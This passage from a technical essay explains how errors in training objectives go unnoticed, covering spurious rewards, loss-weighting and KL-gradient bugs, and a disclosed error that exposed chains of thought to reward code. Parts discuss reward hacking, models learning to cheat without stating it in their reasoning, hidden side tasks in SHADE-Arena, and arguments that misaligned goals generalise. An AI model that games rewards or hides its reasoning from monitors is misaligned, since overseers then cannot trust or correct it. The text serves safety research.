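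The upper limit affects unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token that starts with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, and the remaining updates then move it back down. A token that starts at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1, but it can still reach the lower limit, where the remaining updates move it back up. On balance, clipping therefore favours tokens that were already likely, which reinforces the model's existing behaviour.

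To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, and random rewards brought no reliable gain in any of the three. This supports the explanation, but two of the methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could have prevented a gain. Deleting the clipping code kept the number of updates the same, but the results became erratic, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the main explanation and say that the gains on Qwen may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

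Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they calculate an upper limit for the clipping bias and conclude that it is too small to be a useful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model's output more predictable, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models. The Llama result is the stronger evidence against an explanation specific to Qwen models, because QwQ comes from Qwen's developers. However, that result conflicts with what Shao and colleagues found for Llama, and the two papers are hard to compare because they use different models, prompts and clipping settings.

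### Contaminated benchmarks and memorised answers

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. That rate is hard to explain unless the problems were in the training data. The paper also trained the model with random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for its most common wrong answer. On a benchmark of uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

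Contamination explains why the gains were large on MATH-500 and mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, but not why a model that had memorised the test scored only 49.4% at first, or how wrong rewards could help it remember the answers.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues try to answer both questions. They propose that the model had stored the answers but often failed to retrieve them, and that the training activated a shortcut from the problem to the stored answer. As training with incorrect rewards continued, the model's perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text, which includes the problem. The model was getting better at predicting the answers and worse at predicting the problems. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

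To find the shortcut inside the network, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improved accuracy carried over. The effect was strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21, and they located the retrieval in layers 18 to 20. Copying earlier layers also worked well, so this test alone is weak evidence for the exact location. They could also raise or lower the gain on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in layers 18 to 20, which is better evidence for a shortcut.

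Yan and colleagues counted a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition is one weakness of their work, since the model may have got some of those problems right by using code or formatting its answer better. Their control test suggests that such changes occur. On LiveMathBench, which they consider free of contamination, accuracy rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting and existing abilities.

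### Correct answers among the wrong labels

Another, simpler explanation for the gain from incorrect labels is that some of the labels were correct. Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels of Shao and colleagues and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong ones were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker did not recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

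After removing these examples, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct labels, whereas Shao and colleagues had found a 5-point difference. Rewarding any boxed answer gave about the same result, which suggests that the wrong labels mainly taught the model to present an answer properly. The trained model still did better than the original on its first attempt, but it solved fewer problems than the original when both had several attempts at each.

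Zhu and Kang also trained with random integers as the answer key, and accuracy fell well below that of the untrained model. This is consistent with the coin-flip result, because a random answer key still rewards one particular answer, which is almost always wrong, while a coin flip favours no answer. Their correction therefore explains part of the gain from incorrect labels but none of the gain from random rewards.

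Several of these explanations can be true together because they answer different questions. Clipping might explain how a coin-flip reward changes the model at all, while the use of code and memorised answers would explain why the change raised one model's score on one test. The dispute about clipping is unresolved. Gupta and Joshi note that the competing studies agree that what a model learned earlier can outweigh the J of its checker, and that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

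### If the coin flip were a bug

If a bug replaced the checker's verdict with a coin flip while a team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 would still rise from 49% to about 71%. A team that had never trained the model with correct rewards would have no reason to find this gain disappointing.

The average reward during training would reveal the bug, because it would stay at 0.5 whatever the model did. A wrong answer key is harder to notice, because the model can learn to match it. Zhu and Kang found that their model earned reward easily from wrong labels, since the labels were answers it already tended to give. So the reward and the benchmark score could both rise even though the checker rejected every correct answer.

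The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with deliberately uninformative rewards as a control and testing methods on several model families. If rewards assigned by coin flip raise the score by 21 points and the real reward raises it by 29, only the remaining 8 points are evidence that the reward code works.

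## Why gradient descent does not correct the objective

Training offsets reversed features, drifting biases and even missing position encodings because such faults in the model usually raise the loss, and the gradient then gives a direction in which other parameters can lower it again. But gradient descent depends only on the implemented objective. If a bug changes how the code calculates the loss, the intended loss can rise without affecting any update. For example, if a bug replaced an answer checker with a coin flip, longer training would not repair the checker.

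Suppose one team wants a model that predicts the token after next and writes code that uses the token two positions ahead as the label. Another team wants ordinary next-token prediction but writes the same code by mistake. With the same data and random seed, the two runs produce identical parameters at every step. Any process within the run that corrected the second team's objective would also make the first team's wrong, because the computer has no information that distinguishes the two runs.

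Training can even remove correct behaviour. A model that already completes the kettle sentence with *stove* will stop doing so if training uses *roof* as the label.

The same line of code can be either kind of fault. If a bug reverses the order of the model's output scores both in training and in use, the last layer learns to offset it. If only the training code contains the reversal, the loss falls just as far, but the answers are wrong in use.

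### The feedback amplifier

Electronic amplifiers show the same asymmetry. An amplifier's gain, the ratio of its output to its input, drifts with age and temperature. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories who was trying to reduce distortion on telephone lines, had the idea of subtracting a fraction β of the output from the input. If the amplifier alone has gain A, an input x then gives an output y that satisfies

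y = A(x − βy)

Solving for y/x gives the gain of the whole circuit:

A / (1 + Aβ)

Let A be 1,000 and β be 0.1.

| Fault | Gain of the circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.90 | |
| A falls to 500 | 9.80 | −1% |
| β rises to 0.11 | 9.01 | −9% |

When A halves, the output starts to fall, so the circuit subtracts less from the input and the amplifier receives a stronger signal. This makes up for nearly all of the loss. When β is 10% too high, the circuit subtracts too much and settles at a lower output. Even with an A of one million, the gain would be almost exactly 1/β, which is 9.09 instead of the intended 10.

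The model corresponds to A, and the labels, loss and reward code that measure its error correspond to β. By this analogy, a more capable model would follow a faulty objective more exactly.

The analogy has limits. Feedback in the amplifier leaves a small error, while training adds up corrections over many steps and sometimes removes an error completely. The amplifier also keeps correcting itself in use, whereas a finished model's parameters usually stay fixed. A wrong β changes the amplifier's output by a predictable factor, which an engineer can measure with a known input. An error in the objective, however, can change a model's behaviour in many ways, and developers may have no correct output to compare it with.

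Black's idea works well in electronics because β can depend on a few simple resistors, which are much more stable than the amplifier. Machine learning often lacks such a simple part. The checker for a programming task, for example, may be a complicated program with bugs of its own.

### Changes that leave the optimum alone

Some errors in the objective are harmless because they don't change which model is best. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the ranking of all possible models.

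Both rules have conditions. The factor has to apply to the whole objective. A bug that multiplies the reward by eight but not the KL penalty changes the balance between them. The added amount also has to be the same whatever the model does. Adding 0.2 to the score of every answer does no harm, but adding 0.2 for every move in a game rewards longer games.

Reinforcement learning allows another harmless change. Developers often add small rewards for progress because the real reward comes too late to guide learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the extra reward never changes the best behaviour if it has the form

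F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a move and s′ the state after it. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. The objective multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number such as 0.99, for each step the reward is delayed.

This works because, over an endless run, the agent's actions don't change the total extra reward. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and so do all the later ones. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state.

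A reward without this form can encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose a robot should walk to a door, and the code gives it one point for each metre toward the door but subtracts nothing for each metre back. The robot can then earn unlimited points by walking back and forth. A simulated cyclist rode in loops for this reason, and Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs of this type to rewards that did not come from a potential. Subtracting a point for each metre the robot moves away from the door would make every loop worth zero (with γ equal to 1).

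A mistake in the formula can also turn a harmless change into an objective error. If a programmer leaves out γ and writes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step into a state then adds an extra reward of 1% of the state's potential. In a state with a potential of 100, the agent receives an extra point for every step it stays, so it can get more reward by waiting there than by finishing the task.

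Ng and colleagues also proved that no other additions are safe in every environment, though others can be safe in particular ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result to describe all the changes that preserve the best behaviour.

Several reinforcement learning methods keep an estimate of the future reward for each action, called its Q-value. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding a potential-based reward leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. The extra reward therefore acts like a different starting point, and training can correct a bad one.

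Training with labels can also have harmless errors. If a bug double-counts every example with the input "The kettle is on the", the relative frequencies of *stove* and *table* after that input stay the same. A model with enough capacity still has the same optimum, although a small model may become less accurate on other inputs as it fits the repeated examples. If the bug double-counts only the examples that end in *stove*, the frequencies change, and so does the optimum.

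### Why a small error barely raises the intended loss

Most objective errors change the optimum. Small errors can be hard to detect because they affect the intended loss much less than they affect other aspects of behaviour.

Suppose the intended loss is L, but the code computes L + εD, where D is the unwanted term and ε is a small positive number. For example, if a bug adds a slight penalty for length, D is the average length of the model's answers.

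At the minimum of L, the slope of L is zero. If the parameters move from there by a small amount δ, the loss rises by about

½ δ·Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply L curves in each direction. D normally does have a slope at this point, so it changes by about ∇D·δ. Training minimises the sum of L and εD, and the minimum is where the two slopes cancel:

Hδ + ε∇D = 0, so δ = −εH⁻¹∇D

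Substituting this value of δ gives

rise in L = ½ε² ∇D·H⁻¹∇D

fall in D = ε ∇D·H⁻¹∇D

If ∇D·H⁻¹∇D is 1 and ε is 0.1, the intended loss rises by 0.005 and D falls by 0.1, which is 20 times as much. If ε is 0.01, the intended loss rises by 0.00005 and D falls by 0.01, which is 200 times as much. As the error shrinks, the fall in D becomes larger relative to the rise in the intended loss.

A team could measure the intended loss perfectly and still miss the bug, because two correct runs with different random seeds might easily differ by more than 0.005. Measuring D would reveal the error more clearly, but the team would have to know which D to measure.

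Averaging can hide much larger changes in rare behaviour. Suppose a language model should open one reply in a thousand with an apology, and a bug raises this to one in a hundred. On text with the correct frequency of apologies, the loss rises by 0.0067 per reply, which is only about 0.00001 per token if a reply has 500 tokens.

The formula for δ is a standard result in statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to estimate how much each training example had affected a model. Here D is the loss on one example, and a small negative ε removes that example from the average. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining.

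The derivation assumes that L curves upward in every direction, and *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) lists this among the assumptions behind the method. Deep networks usually violate this assumption because many changes to their parameters leave the training loss almost the same. In those directions, a small error can change behaviour even more. If the curvature is a hundred times smaller, an ε of 0.01 is enough to raise L by 0.005, and D then falls by 1 instead of 0.1.

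*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so generalise differently to new inputs. It concludes that standard tests are not enough to establish that a widely used general system is safe.

Real runs also tend to stop before reaching the minimum. The intended loss L still has a slope at that point, so a small objective error can raise or lower it in proportion to ε.

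### Ties between equally good answers

Even a tiny error in the reward can completely change the optimal behaviour. Suppose a short solution and a long one are both correct and both earn a reward of 1. Any mixture of the two is then optimal. If a bug adds 0.001 to the reward for the long solution, the only optimal behaviour is to give the long solution every time. The best possible reward rises by only 0.001, but the share of long solutions might go from 0 to 100%.

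*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves the general result that the best achievable reward always changes smoothly with the reward function, but the best behaviour can jump if several actions are equally good. Such ties are common when the code checks only the final answer, because honest reasoning and an invented justification for a guess earn the same reward. Developers can also break ties deliberately, for instance with a small penalty for wordy answers.

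Xu's theorem is about optimal behaviour, and a short training run might end before a difference of 0.001 had any effect, but GRPO can magnify such a difference. If all 16 answers in a group are correct and eight of them earn the extra 0.001, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the rewards into roughly +1 and −1. The update is then about as strong as if half of the answers had been wrong.

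Xu also proved that an entropy bonus, a reward for varied output, prevents the jump. With a bonus of strength τ, the optimal probability of an answer with reward r is proportional to exp(r/τ). If τ is 0.1, the bug raises the share of long solutions only from 50% to 50.25%. But the bonus also leaves some probability on wrong answers. With one right answer of reward 1 and one wrong answer of reward 0, the wrong answer's probability is less than 0.01% at a τ of 0.1, but 12% at a τ of 0.5.

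### Beliefs and goals

A related argument about far more capable systems comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stated it in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. His colleague Nate Soares developed it the same year in *A central AI alignment problem*.

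Questions about how the world works have roughly one right answer. A system with the wrong answer makes bad predictions, and gradient descent then corrects the error. Yudkowsky wrote, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Soares adds that systems can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so training leads different systems toward similar abilities.

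The next premise is that goals have no such single answer, because a system can pursue any of countless goals competently and consistently. Some of these goals produce good behaviour in every training situation but bad behaviour elsewhere, and the training loss cannot distinguish them from the intended goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that when a system's abilities extend far beyond its training, its good behaviour will not extend with them. Their main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but humans did not adopt this as their goal once they could understand it, and they invented contraception.

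The asymmetry in training code supports only part of Yudkowsky's argument. It explains why gradient descent does not correct a faulty objective, but it does not support his claim that a perfectly coded objective need not become the system's goal. The closest parallel to the asymmetry is his point that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings learns the errors too. A network likewise learns to read a 4 as a 9 if most 4s in its training data are labeled 9.

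That example also shows a weakness in the premise about beliefs. During training, "reality" consists of the data and the code that scores the output. If these contain a consistent mistake, the model can learn a false belief that training will not correct.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives a better reason to expect an asymmetry. General abilities help with almost any objective, including a faulty one. If a bug replaces weather data with Spanish Wikipedia, the model learns less about weather but may still become more knowledgeable and capable. The essay also argues that a capable model can correct some of its own mistakes later. If faulty data have taught it that answers to logarithm problems usually start with 2, it can find the error when its calculations for a bridge design don't fit together.

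A flaw in a model's values is different. Suppose faulty ratings have taught the model to make people dependent on it as well as to be kind. The model may notice that it encourages dependence, but it will judge this tendency by its current values, which include the flaw. The essay's examples are invented, and it reports no experiment comparing the two kinds of flaw, but it plausibly explains how training code with many bugs can still produce a capable model.

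Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children, for example, know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models, which predict human ratings, are often small additions to a language model and still work well. People constantly write about their values, so a language model learns a great deal about those values from ordinary text. When the model is unsure about an outcome, it can treat that outcome as bad.

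These are good reasons to think that a model can learn what people value. They are weaker reasons to be reassured about bugs, because an error in the objective can leave that knowledge intact and reward something else. Millidge also concedes that unconstrained training directly against a reward model could find cases that the reward model scores wrongly.

Other replies dispute the comparison with evolution. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that natural selection acts directly on behaviour, while an AI system can learn its picture of the world separately from its reward function and its plans. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, describes Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace's argument that evolution did fairly well by its own standard, since humans have not died out and most still want children.

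The review suggests that much of the disagreement is about supervision. People who examine each step of an AI system's work can correct its behaviour as new situations arise. But if the system develops new ideas and options on its own for a long time, nobody will notice that its goals have become a poor guide. Training code also needs supervision, because a person has to compare the model's behaviour with what the team meant. In late 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and that the harder problem was ensuring good behaviour in situations they could not check.

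### How far pretraining limits the damage

Pretraining, the next-word prediction that comes before reinforcement learning, can limit the effect of a faulty reward. In the spurious-rewards experiments, random rewards seemed mostly to bring out what the model had already learned.

A KL penalty strengthens this effect. If τ is the strength of the penalty and p₀ the probability of an answer before reinforcement learning, the optimal probability after it is proportional to

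p₀ × exp(r/τ)

Suppose a bug gives a reward of 1 to an unwanted kind of answer and 0 to everything else. If τ is 0.1, the odds of the unwanted answer rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and halving τ squares that factor.

| Probability before training | Optimum with τ = 0.1 | Optimum with τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% | 83% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

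Pretraining therefore protects well against behaviour that was extremely rare at the start, as long as the penalty is strong enough, but hardly at all against behaviour that was merely uncommon. A strong penalty also limits what the model can learn from a correct reward, so developers have a reason to weaken it.

Short runs provide some protection even without a penalty, because a reward can't strengthen an answer that the model never produces. A run of 300 steps with 1,000 answers per step produces 300,000 answers. If one answer in a million is unwanted, and training doesn't otherwise make such answers more likely, there is about a 74% chance that none will appear. If one in a hundred is unwanted, about ten would appear in the first step.

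Whether pretraining helps thus depends on what the bug rewards. Instructions for a crime may be very rare in a model's answers, but flattery, padding and exaggerated claims of success are common in human writing, so pretraining would do little to stop a faulty reward from reinforcing them.

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributed misbehaviour in current models mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. Developers had tried to prevent this with character training, which aims to give a model a stable personality and good values. They had also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable there, so that it is less likely to carry over to other situations. According to the post, these methods had not solved the problem in practice. This is a judgement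 rather than an experimental result, and the post leaves open how much of the misbehaviour would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their existing training tasks.

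## Objective errors found after training had succeeded

A reversed sign in the objective makes training optimise for the opposite of what was intended. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes a case at OpenAI, in early work on training language models from human ratings. The model learned to continue text in a style people had asked for, such as a positive tone. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward.

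Let r be the score for a text and τ the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the model close to ordinary language. The code should have maximised r − τ × KL. A bug reversed the sign of the whole expression and also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the code maximised −r − τ × KL. The penalty therefore still worked, and the model kept writing fluent text while making it as negative as it could, a result the paper calls "maximally bad output". If the bug had only reversed the whole expression, the code would have maximised −r + τ × KL, which rewards the model for moving away from ordinary language, and the output would soon have become gibberish.

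Maximising −r is no harder than maximising r, so the optimisation worked as well as it would have with the right sign. The error was still easy to find, because anyone who read a few of the model's texts could see they were the opposite of what the team wanted. Other objective errors change the output less, or change something that people rarely check. One such error stayed in widely used training software for about three years after someone first noticed it.

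### Unequal weights from gradient accumulation

Processing a large batch of training text all at once takes a lot of memory. Gradient accumulation uses less by splitting the batch into micro-batches, computing their gradients one after another, and updating the parameters once with the combined gradient. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

The intended loss is the average over all tokens in the batch. The faulty code instead averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then took the average of those averages. The two methods agree if every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. But suppose that one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 990 tokens with a mean loss of 2:

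correct loss = (10 × 4 + 990 × 2) / 1,000 = 2.02

faulty loss = (4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

Each token should have a weight of 1/1,000. In the faulty version, a token in the short micro-batch has a weight of 1/20, which is 50 times the correct weight, and a token in the long one has a weight of 1/1,980, about half the correct weight.

A run with this error looks normal because every token has a positive weight, so the model still learns to predict all of the text. An engineer who sees a loss of 3.0 also has no reason to think it should be 2.02.

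The wrong weights can nevertheless change what the model learns. Suppose half of the training replies to a question are 10 tokens long and half are 990, and each reply forms its own micro-batch. Suppose also that the first token shows whether a reply is short or long. With correct weights, the best model starts a short reply about half the time. With the faulty weights, the first token of a short reply counts 99 times as much as that of a long one, so the best model starts a short reply 99% of the time. Real micro-batches often contain several texts, which weakens the effect.

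*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), an article by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, dates the first discovery of the problem to 2021. Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Both times, the clue was that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch, although the two should be equivalent.

Adding the gradients in higher precision made no difference, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding errors built up as the program added many small gradients. Unsloth then trained with a total batch of 16 texts, split into different numbers of micro-batches, and the loss rose with the number of micro-batches. When the company removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the division had to be the cause.

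The article also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always at least as high as the correct one, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, which means that short texts have a higher loss per token. If the 10 tokens in the example had a mean loss of 1 instead of 4, the correct loss would be 1.99 and the faulty one 1.5, so the bug could also have made a run look better than it was. Short texts probably tend to have a higher loss per token, because a model has little context near the start of a text, and this would explain the higher curves.

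Unsloth tested whether the bug affected the trained model by training small sets of added parameters with and without accumulation and measuring the distance between them. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of micro-batches increased, while ordinary rounding accounted for only 0.0068. The bug therefore changed the parameters, but Unsloth did not test whether it made the models less useful.

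Unsloth's claim that the error harmed everyone's training, including pretraining, is probably too broad. Pretraining code usually packs texts into fixed-length blocks, so all micro-batches have the same number of tokens. Fine-tuning on conversations is more likely to be affected because replies vary in length.

Unsloth and Hugging Face corrected the training program in the transformers library within days of the article, and it now divides by the number of tokens to predict in the whole batch. But Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns programmers who write their own loss function to include this number in it. If they leave it out, the program divides by the number of micro-batches, so new code can easily bring the error back.

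### A missing token at the end of each reply

Some tokens are supposed to have no weight in the loss. In fine-tuning on conversations, a loss mask selects the tokens that count. It usually leaves out the user's messages, because the model only has to write the replies. Each reply ends with a special token, and the program stops generating text when the model produces it.

Wen and colleagues found that the mask in training code for GLM-5.3-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also left out this final token. Training therefore never taught the model to stop. The bug was in software for further training of the released model, so it isn't evidence that Z.ai made the same mistake.

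The loss fell as usual because it still included the rest of each conversation. Even with a correct mask, the problem would barely have been visible in the average loss. Suppose a model gives the final token a probability of 0.5 where a well-trained model would give it 0.99. Half of the replies would then run past their proper end, but in a reply of 200 tokens the average loss would rise by only 0.0034 with a correct mask, and not at all with the faulty one.

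Wen and colleagues do not report how a model trained with this mask behaved. The effect could be mild, because the released model had already learned when to stop and the faulty training did not directly discourage stopping. A model that had never learned to use the token would probably keep generating text after its answer was complete, and its first users would notice.

The Amazon team found the error without training anything. Their system compares the tokens and labels that the training code produces with a reference built from the model's official conversation format. Of the 12 problems they found with tokens or masks, 11 were silent, and all 11 were first found by checks on individual stages, such as this comparison.

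### Longer wrong answers

Reinforcement learning code can also give tokens the wrong weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked five open-source programs for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm on which GRPO is based. Both algorithms give each answer an advantage, a number that is positive if the answer did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The PPO formula adds up the advantage over all the tokens in the answer. All five programs, including the popular TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, then divided the sum by the length of the answer, which the formula does not do.

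Suppose the model writes two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and both have an advantage of −1. Under the formula, every token in both answers should get a push of −1. Dividing by answer length instead gives each token −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the short answer ten times as strongly per token, and long answers make up a growing share of the model's mistakes. Among correct answers, the division encourages short ones more strongly.

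The published GRPO formula includes the same division, so it is a design flaw in GRPO programs and an implementation error in PPO programs. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where dividing by the length is harmless because the blocks of text are all equally long. In reinforcement learning, the length depends on what the model writes.

This error was especially hard to notice because its symptom looked like progress. In early 2025 DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning advanced reasoning, such as checking its own work. Other groups then reproduced the trend, including two that used PPO. PPO's formula has no length bias, but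 Liu and colleagues found the division in both groups' code. Some of the growth these two groups saw may therefore have come from a bug.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer with both methods as the reward rose, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the reward began to level off. On benchmark problems, Dr. GRPO made the wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

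*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias in a simpler training method. Models trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer answers than models trained only on correct ones, as expected if the weakened penalty for long mistakes causes the bias.

Correcting the division does not always improve results. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), which trained models to answer questions using search tools, found no clear performance gain from Dr. GRPO and did not establish why. This is compatible with the findings of Liu and colleagues, who mainly reported shorter answers, not more accurate ones. A team that tracked only accuracy could easily miss the bug and generate many useless tokens.

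### A KL penalty with the wrong gradient

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that a common way of programming the KL penalty does not restrain the model as intended. If p(y) is the probability that the current model gives to an answer y, and p₀(y) is the original model's probability, the penalty is proportional to

KL(p, p₀) = average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over answers y written by the current model

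Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly for a language model, because there are too many possible answers. The code therefore samples a few answers and averages the logarithm over them, which gives a correct estimate. The error arises when the code has the software library differentiate this estimate automatically.

A change in the parameters affects the average in two ways. It changes the logarithm for each answer, and it changes how often the model writes that answer. By the time the library computes the gradient, the sampled answers are fixed, so it accounts only for the change in the logarithm. This part averages to zero:

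Σ p(y) ∇ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, the penalty therefore has no effect on the model and only adds noise to the updates.

Many programs use a less noisy estimate with an extra term:

ln(p/p₀) + p₀/p − 1

The extra term, p₀/p − 1, averages to zero, so it doesn't change the expected value of the estimate, but it changes the gradient to that of KL(p₀, p), with the two models swapped. This reverse divergence also pulls the model back toward its starting point, so the penalty still works, though by accident. If a programmer doubled the extra term, the estimate would have the same average, but the pull would be twice as strong.

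Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows how strongly each version of the penalty pulls the model back as it comes to favour one answer. The numbers are gradients with respect to the difference between the two answers' scores.

| Probability of the favoured answer | Correct penalty | Logarithm only | With the extra term |
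|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.90 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.490 |

Close to the starting point, the version with the extra term is almost exactly right. At 0.99 it pulls about eleven times too hard.

Tang and Munos found the same pattern. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the version with the extra term gave about the same trade-off between reward and distance from the original model as the correct penalty. They think this is because the model stayed close to its starting point. The version with only the logarithm did not restrain the model at any strength. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters by minimising the divergence between them. The two models started far apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the version with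 the extra term made little progress.

They also describe a related mistake in many programs, which apply the penalty to each token separately without accounting for an early token's effect on all the later ones. In the imitation experiment, a gradient that included this effect reduced the divergence faster.

Tang and Munos found the swapped divergence by working out the mathematics. A normal reinforcement learning run would not have revealed it. They confirmed the error on a toy problem with 100 possible answers, where they could calculate the exact gradient. With more samples, the correct estimates came closer to the exact value, while the faulty ones stayed wrong by a fixed amount. They warn that such errors may affect the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct, and note that the published pseudocode for GRPO describes the same approach.

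In some cases, the swapped divergence could make a large difference to safety. In the earlier example of a faulty reward of 1 for an unwanted answer, the intended penalty with a τ of 0.1 limited the answer's probability to 2.2%, up from one in a million. With the swapped divergence, the optimum is about 90%, and would be the same if the answer had started at one in 100 million. KL(p₀, p) averages over the original model's answers, so an answer that the original model almost never gave adds almost nothing to it. It grows only when the new answer takes probability away from the usual ones. A run might never reach this optimum, however, because it first has to produce the unwanted answer.

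Another group of researchers noticed the reversal at about the same time and discussed it as one of several possible designs for the penalty, while Tang and Munos call it a bug. Either description can be right, depending on which divergence a team meant to use.

### Reward code that could see the chain of thought

An objective error can also come from giving the reward code information it should not have. Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to detect plans to misbehave. If the reward falls whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat, the model can get a higher reward by cheating without writing about it. Some developers therefore try not to let the reward depend on the chain of thought.

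Reinforcement learning always changes the chain of thought somewhat, because it makes reasoning that leads to a good answer more likely. The concern is additional pressure on how the reasoning looks.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, disclosed that a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic generally did not train against chains of thought. The affected tasks were using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

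These training runs were unlikely to look unusual, because the other 92% of episodes were unaffected, and even in the exposed ones the model could still earn reward by doing the task well.

Anthropic does not know how much the error affected the final model. It considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, one of its tests, a model must carry out a side task without being detected. When the chain of thought was long, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. This is weak evidence about the error's effect, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had been trained with the same error.

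In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. The exact wording therefore contained no useful hidden information, at least in mathematics. The test cannot show whether the model leaves some of its reasoning out of the text.

Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's procedures more than the likely damage to this model. An earlier, separate error had already exposed chains of thought in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, near the end of training. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have changed its process then. It estimated that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable check of the training tasks. It also expected such mistakes to become more common as AI systems do more of the development work, and more dangerous as developers rely on safety tests that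 training may have accidentally distorted.

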